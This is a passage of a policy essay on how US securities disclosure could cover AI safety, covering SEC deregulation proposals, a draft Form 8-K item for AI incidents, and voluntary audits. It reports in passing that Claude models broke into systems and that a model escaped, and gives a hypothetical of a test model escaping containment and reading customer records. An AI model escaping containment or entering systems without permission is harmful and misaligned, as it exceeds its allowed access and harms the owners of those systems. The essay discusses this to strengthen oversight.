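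The conflict minerals rule gives a rough idea of how much activity can escape in this way. *Supply Chain Due Diligence* (Moreau-Kastler and Varaschin, 2025) reports that exports of tin, tantalum and tungsten from the region fell by 76% after the rule, but that traders rerouted about a quarter of the lost trade through secretive jurisdictions. The rule had the advantage that large American buyers could insist on certificates from foreign suppliers that filed nothing with the SEC. Businesses that use AI could similarly demand safety evidence from a private developer, but few seem likely to insist while that developer's model is cheaper.

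### Looking for early signs

Researchers usually use an event study to test whether investors care about safety news. They estimate how a company's shares normally move with the market, then check whether the shares did unusually well or badly around the news. Maciá, for example, estimated the normal pattern from trading between 60 and 30 days before each filing. Anthropic had traded for only 11 days by 4 December, too few for that method.

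Even with more data, we could learn little from a single event. If Anthropic's shares reacted to an escape as mining shares reacted on average to an imminent danger order, they would fall by 0.39%. For a company worth about $1.5 trillion, that is nearly $6 billion, but nobody could distinguish it from noise in a share that fell about 8% on its second day of trading. The mining researchers could detect small effects because they averaged over many orders at many companies. Only six American developers are listed, and news about rockets, advertising, software or cloud computing also moves the share prices of five of them. Anthropic, the sixth, is therefore the best test case, but enough incidents will take years to accumulate.

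Its offering gives one weak hint, since the break-ins by Claude models did not deter buyers. Buyers may have thought the break-ins unimportant, but Maciá's results suggest a more troubling possibility, that the frank account of the break-ins made the shares more attractive. A single price is not enough to distinguish these explanations from investors' general enthusiasm for AI.

It should be easier to test whether listing changes what developers publish than whether it changes what they do. The SEC's letters may show whether its staff prompted the safety text that Anthropic added to its prospectus in November, but even if the staff did, that would not show that Anthropic handled any model differently.

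To tell whether a developer's conduct has changed, outsiders need to compare numbers from before and after the listing. Chakravorti notes that Anthropic's disclosures about its public benefit describe effort more than results, which makes them a poor baseline. SpaceX has been listed for longer, but its prospectus covered xAI alongside rockets and satellites, so a change in one paragraph about AI could mean very little.

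Anthropic used about 6% of its AI research computing for safety in a sample week in July. This is a useful baseline, and the company could repeat the measurement in its first annual report. A fall to 3% would be a warning even if total safety spending had risen, because it would mean that work on making models more capable was growing faster than safety work.

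## Choosing how to change the rules

No rule requires Anthropic to repeat its measurement of safety computing, and most of the changes the SEC proposed in 2026 would reduce what companies have to publish. The SEC does not appear to have adopted any of them by early December. On 13 November its chairman, Paul Atkins, still called them "previously proposed actions" (SEC, 2026).

### The SEC's plans for less disclosure

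| Proposal in 2026 | What it would change | Would it reach Anthropic? |
|---|---|---|
| Half-yearly reports (5 May) | One half-year report could replace three quarterly ones | Yes, if Anthropic chose it |
| Lighter duties (19 May) | Most companies, and every newcomer for five years, would disclose less | Yes, until its annual report for 2031 |
| Easier follow-on offerings (19 May) | Newly listed companies could use a short registration form sooner | Yes, about a year sooner than now |
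| Retail access to private markets (30 September) | Individuals could invest in private companies more easily, mostly through funds | Not directly, but it could help OpenAI stay private |
| Executive pay (13 November) | Companies would usually detail the pay of two executives instead of five or more | Yes |

Under the SEC's proposed rule, every company that now reports quarterly could choose to report half-yearly instead, according to Fenwick's *SEC Releases Proposed Semiannual Reporting Rule* (2026). Orrick's *SEC proposes elective semiannual reporting option for public companies* (2026) explains that a company would do this by ticking a box on the cover of its annual report. The company would then file a new Form 10-S, which would have the same contents as a 10-Q but cover six months.

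Half-yearly reporting could delay news of a safety incident. Suppose a newly listed developer's model escapes on 1 September and nothing requires a current report. At present, the company would have to consider the escape when it wrote its next 10-Q, due in mid-November. With half-yearly reports, it could wait for the annual report at the end of March, seven months after the escape. Executives would also certify their disclosure controls twice a year instead of four times. Companies could still announce results for the other quarters on Form 8-K, as Deloitte's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies* notes, but an earnings announcement doesn't have to include updated risk factors or a certification.

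Atkins's best example is a biotech company with no revenue that pays for quarterly reports containing little news while it waits years for drug approval. The Chinese finance site CFi.CN reported his argument in *SEC主席力挺半年报可选方案 称可减轻企业披露负担* (2026). Anthropic, a very different company, went from an operating profit to a loss between the second and third quarters. Under half-yearly reporting, a listed company could leave such a change out of its periodic reports until the following spring.

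More than 200,000 people sent the SEC comments on the plan, and a tracker at Ohio State University found that 99% opposed it, according to the Keep It Quarterly campaign's *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026). Campaigns can easily produce letters, so the objections of professional bodies are better evidence. *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* (Almazora, 2026) reported that the CFA Institute and two other groups warned of wider information gaps and higher costs for advisers and their clients. Four accounting scholars argued in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) that the SEC overstated the benefits and understated the harms.

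The plan for lighter duties could do more to reduce what developers say about safety. In *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), the SEC proposed dividing companies into two groups, with only "large accelerated filers" following the full rules. To qualify as one, a company would need at least $2 billion of shares held by outside investors for two consecutive years, and at least 60 months of reporting. A company can now qualify after 12 months of reporting, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Streamlined Filer Status Categories*. Under the proposal, even a very large newcomer would have lighter duties for its first five years of reporting.

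Companies in the lighter group would provide two years of audited accounts instead of three, and less detail about executives' pay. The law professor George Georgiev writes in a comment letter that they could also leave risk factors out of their periodic reports (Georgiev 2026). Anthropic could then omit the section in which it described its models' break-ins, except when it sold more shares to the public.

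Anthropic's lawyers might keep the risk factors section anyway, because meaningful warnings help protect a listed company's forecasts. But *Macquarie* gives them a reason to drop it, since a company that publishes no risk factors can't mislead anyone with them. A developer with several incidents and few forecasts would gain the most from dropping the section.

The SEC defends the plan by estimating that the lighter group would contain about 81% of companies but only 6.5% of the value of publicly held shares. It made this estimate before SpaceX and Anthropic, now worth more than $3 trillion together, were listed. Georgiev also rejects judging the plan by the group's share of total value, because materiality is legally determined one company at a time. His list of companies that would move to the lighter group includes GE Vernova, a power equipment maker with $144 billion of publicly held shares.

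The SEC asked the public whether "the very largest new registrants" need five years of relief. If it excluded them from the relief, Anthropic and SpaceX would keep their full disclosure duties, and small companies would still benefit.

Atkins wants to reverse a long decline in the number of listed American companies, from more than 8,000 in 1996 to about 4,000 in 2024. He thinks costly rules keep companies away. The SEC adds that even a listed company with light disclosure duties is more transparent than a private one. In a letter to Atkins on 30 October 2026, a group of senators replied that he had the cause wrong. They argued that companies stay private because raising money privately has become so easy, and cited Ewens and Farre-Mensa's study. They said the SEC should tighten the rules for private markets instead.

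Atkins can cite OpenAI, whose finance chief gave the burden of public reporting as one reason to delay listing. But SpaceX and Anthropic both listed under the existing rules, and OpenAI has already filed a draft. Lighter duties would probably do little to speed up OpenAI's listing, while Anthropic's investors could lose information immediately.

The other plan of 19 May would make it easier to sell more shares after listing. Securities Law Blog's *SEC Proposes Simplification Of Filer Status Categories* lists wider access to Form S-3 among the plan's five parts. The form is short because it refers readers to the company's existing reports. Anthropic would normally have to wait until late 2027 to use it. Earlier access would help Anthropic pay for computing, but would also give SEC staff less chance to question the company before each sale. Investors could still sue over errors in the reports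 the form refers to.

The plans of 30 September would make private markets more attractive, which works against the plans of May. The SEC (2026) proposed to let funds that are open to the public pay their managers a share of the profits, as private funds do, and to relax the rules for "interval funds", which buy back investors' shares only at set times. It also asked whether people should qualify as accredited investors by passing an exam or holding a credential such as an accountant's license. Anyone who qualified this way would no longer count toward the limit of 500 non-accredited holders, so a private developer could take on more individual shareholders before it had to report.

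Atkins says that demand for private investments is growing and that individuals should be able to take part, with protection from fraud. Advisor Perspectives' *The SEC Should Protect Investors, Not Private Funds* (2026) warns that making it far easier for fund managers to tap ordinary people's savings could have unintended consequences. State securities regulators had asked the SEC to improve Form D and make private markets more transparent before it widened access (NASAA, 2025). Improving transparency first makes sense for AI developers, because savers who own part of OpenAI through a fund will want financial statements from OpenAI as well as from the fund.

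Atkins's review of Regulation S-K has so far produced the proposal on executive pay. Under it, companies would usually report pay in detail only for the chief executive and the finance chief, so shareholders might no longer learn whether the head of research receives a bonus for launching models on time. The review also covers the items on risk factors and cybersecurity.

### A standard disclosure about AI

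The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee wants more disclosure about AI. In December 2025 it voted 14 to 2, with two abstentions, to recommend new guidance, according to SEC's *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025* (2025). Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes its three parts:

1. Companies would define what they mean by "artificial intelligence".
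2. They would say whether the board or one of its committees oversees their use of AI.
3. They would report the effects of AI on their own operations and on products for consumers, if those effects are material.

The committee cited figures showing that 60% of S&P 500 companies considered AI a material risk but only 15% described how their boards oversaw AI. It suggested adding the guidance to existing items of Regulation S-K and giving companies up to a year to prepare.

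Atkins answered that the rules already require companies to report material facts about AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Chairman Atkins Spurns AI Reporting Push for Companies* (2025). He urged the SEC to "resist the temptation" to write detailed requirements for every new thing that affects a business. In a speech the following March, he said he was aiming for the "minimum effective dose of regulation", according to Gunderson Dettmer.

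Atkins is right that a materiality rule already covers much of what the committee wants. His answer does less to make disclosures comparable, because each company still chooses its own facts and wording. But the committee was mainly thinking of companies that use AI, such as airlines that set fares with it. Its guidance would add little to Anthropic's prospectus, which already describes the board and discusses AI for hundreds of pages. It would not require Anthropic to disclose the number of containment failures or the share of computing used for safety.

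A more useful item would require developers to disclose a few such numbers, with fixed definitions. The mining study suggests this can work for events that are frequent and easy to count. But developers would have an incentive to run easier tests, so the item would also need to specify which tests qualify.

### An incident item for Form 8-K

Annual numbers would arrive too late for someone deciding this week whether to trust a developer. A new Form 8-K item could require prompt reports of safety incidents, including those the company considers financially unimportant. The table shows one possible draft.

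| Part | Draft rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | One of the company's models enters a computer system without the owner's permission, or an outsider copies the weights of a model the company has not published | A fixed list leaves less room for argument than materiality |
| Deadline | Four business days after anyone responsible for testing or security learns of the event | The company can't gain time by postponing a decision |
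| Security delay | Up to 30 days, renewable, if the US Attorney General finds a serious risk to national security or public safety | Item 1.05 on cyber incidents has a similar system |
| Must include | The date, what happened, the number of systems, any known harm, and how many similar events occurred that year | Readers can compare companies |
| May leave out | The method, any unrepaired flaw and the victim's name | Attackers could use the details |

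The draft leaves out deaths linked to chatbots. A company can rarely work out in four days whether its product contributed to a death, and its lawyers would see any filing as an admission of fault.

Suppose that on Monday, 3 May 2027, Tallow tests a model's hacking skills in what should be a closed environment. The model gets out through a flaw in widely used software and reads 40,000 customer records on another company's server. An engineer notices on Wednesday and stops it. Tallow expects to spend $20 million on the response, which is 0.005% of its $400 billion value. Tallow would probably not have to file anything under Item 1.05, because the server belongs to someone else and the cost is tiny relative to Tallow's value.

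Under the draft, Tallow must file by Tuesday, 11 May. The software's maker needs until 20 May to repair the flaw, so Tallow asks for a delay. If the Attorney General does not agree in time, Tallow can file on the 11th without mentioning the software:

> On 3 May a model under test entered another company's server without permission and read about 40,000 customer records. We stopped it on 5 May and have told the company. This was the second such event in the 1,200 tests we have run this year. We do not expect the cost to be material to our results.

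The draft covers this incident, but it also covers a common kind of crime by customers. If a criminal uses Tallow's model to break into a bank, the model has entered a system without permission. Tallow could have to file every time it learned of such a crime, and readers would soon ignore the filings. The trigger should therefore cover only a system that nobody directed the model to enter. Tallow's test would still qualify, because its engineers had directed the model only at a practice target.

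Preventing a company from avoiding the deadline by not looking for incidents is harder. Anthropic found its models' break-ins after OpenAI's announcement prompted it to search records it already had. The SEC could require developers to state each year how they monitor tests and what share of the records they review. That would expose a company that reviews almost nothing, but investors would have to trust the company's figure unless someone checked it.

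### Reaching private developers

OpenAI would not have to file under this item while it remained outside the reporting system. A rule-maker who wants to include private developers can change how companies count their shareholders or base the reporting requirement on company size instead.

Congress set the limits on the number of holders, but it left the SEC some power to define who counts as a "holder of record". The SEC could count each investor in a pooled investment vehicle. Tallow had 476 holders when it was private, including 12 vehicles with 9,000 investors. If the SEC counted those investors instead of the vehicles, Tallow would have 9,464 holders, above the limit of 2,000. Counting employees again would take an act of Congress, because Congress excluded them in 2012.

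This change would fit the purpose of securities law, since it would protect people who own part of a company but can't question its managers. But a developer could avoid the new rule by raising all its money from 200 institutions. The SEC would also need to decide whether to count the people an institution invests for, because a pension fund may invest on behalf of a million people.

A size threshold would cover a developer with 200 institutional investors. In 2022, Senator Jack Reed proposed a law that would have required private companies above a certain size to report, but Congress did not pass it. Valuation is an awkward measure of size because a company raising money could negotiate a price just below the threshold. Revenue or total money raised would be harder to manipulate. A threshold of $10 billion raised would require OpenAI to report while leaving nearly all ordinary startups exempt.

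The case for a size threshold depends on what the reports are for. Two hundred institutions can demand accounts and test results themselves, so they hardly need the SEC's help. The reports would mostly benefit outsiders, and Congress would have to decide that their interest justifies the cost. Lawmakers also risk using up their effort on financial reports that reveal little about models.

A less burdensome first step would be to expand Form D, the short notice of a private sale. The SEC could require the final amount raised and revenue, which companies can now decline to give. Companies still would not have to disclose risk factors, but outsiders would get figures that now leak to journalists.

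### What the law lets the SEC require

The Securities Act lets the SEC require information that is "necessary or appropriate in the public interest or for the protection of investors". Supporters of broader disclosure emphasize the phrase "in the public interest". Opponents reply that the whole act concerns investors, so the SEC can't demand facts that matter only to other people.

The SEC already requires companies to disclose some facts that may not be material, such as small deals with insiders. But these disclosures concern how managers treat the company's owners, so a count of escaped models would fit less naturally among them. The agency's climate rule of March 2024 faced the same objection. States and companies sued, arguing in part that the SEC had exceeded its authority, and in March 2025 the SEC stopped defending the rule in court.

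Courts have also become stricter about agencies that claim broad powers from general words in a statute. Under the "major questions" doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress for a decision of great economic or political significance. Opponents of an AI incident item would cite this doctrine. Georgiev instead uses it against deregulation, arguing that the SEC may lack authority to exempt most public companies from rules that Congress designed for them.

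Congress can remove this problem by ordering the SEC to write a rule, as it did for mine safety and conflict minerals. Mine owners must file a Form 8-K about an imminent danger order whether or not it is material. But the First Amendment limits even Congress's power to make a company speak.

The main case is *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC*. The conflict minerals rule made some companies state, in their reports and on their websites, that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". A company might have to say this simply because it could not trace its metals. In 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington struck down that requirement, and in 2015 it reached the same result on rehearing, with one of the three judges dissenting. The majority thought the label made companies confess moral responsibility for a war. Companies still had to investigate their suppliers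 and file reports.

An incident item should therefore require plain facts. Tallow and its critics can both accept the statement "A model entered another company's server on 3 May." A required statement that Tallow's models "have not been found to be safe" would closely resemble the label the court rejected. A rule requiring every developer to estimate the chance of human extinction might too, because experts disagree about it and any answer would be an opinion. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit held, on similar grounds, that a California law probably violated the Constitution by requiring social media companies to report how they defined hate speech and misinformation.

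These limits favor the narrow, countable disclosures that the mining study also supports. They leave disclosure of the largest risks mostly to the company's judgment of what is material.

### Auditors outside securities law

The White House has instead relied on voluntary commitments. On 3 December 2026 it said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines put into practice the commitments in September's White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

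The plan covers OpenAI regardless of how many shareholders it has, and it need not depend on whether a danger affects a company's share price. It leaves out Microsoft, Amazon and every foreign developer.

Its basic design comes from financial auditing. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, managers assess their controls over the accounts each year, and at large companies an outside auditor also tests them. Auditors who find a serious weakness must report it in writing to the managers and the board's audit committee. An AI auditor could similarly check whether engineers ran the tests they promised, whether somebody recorded the results, and whether a bad result reached the person who approved the launch.

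That would fill a gap in securities law, which requires no audit of disclosure controls. It is also more realistic than certifying that a model is safe. Financial auditors can compare a company's books with detailed accounting standards, but nobody has an equally reliable way to measure whether a model would deceive its makers.

The White House has adopted less of what makes financial audits trustworthy. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect audit firms and restricted the other services they can sell to the companies they audit. Enron's auditor had earned $25 million from the audit in 2000 and $27 million from other work. A firm that audits a developer's safety controls and also sells it testing services would have the same conflict of interest. The January standards may address this conflict, but by then the companies should already have chosen their auditors.

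It is also unclear who will read the auditors' findings and what happens to a company that ignores them. A voluntary plan has no equivalent of section 11 of the Securities Act, and a company could presumably withdraw.

Securities law could supply part of what is missing. If Anthropic told investors that an outside auditor had approved its safety controls when the auditor had reported a serious weakness, shareholders and the SEC could treat that as an ordinary false statement. Congress could go further and require listed developers to disclose any serious weakness the auditor found. The disclosure would be a factual report of the auditor's conclusion, so it should be easier to defend under the First Amendment than a government-written label. Auditors might respond by describing fewer weaknesses as serious.

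The government currently plans to treat the two kinds of audit differently. If the SEC adopts its proposal for newly listed companies, Anthropic and SpaceX will have outside auditors for their AI controls about five years before any auditor has to give an opinion on their controls over financial reporting.
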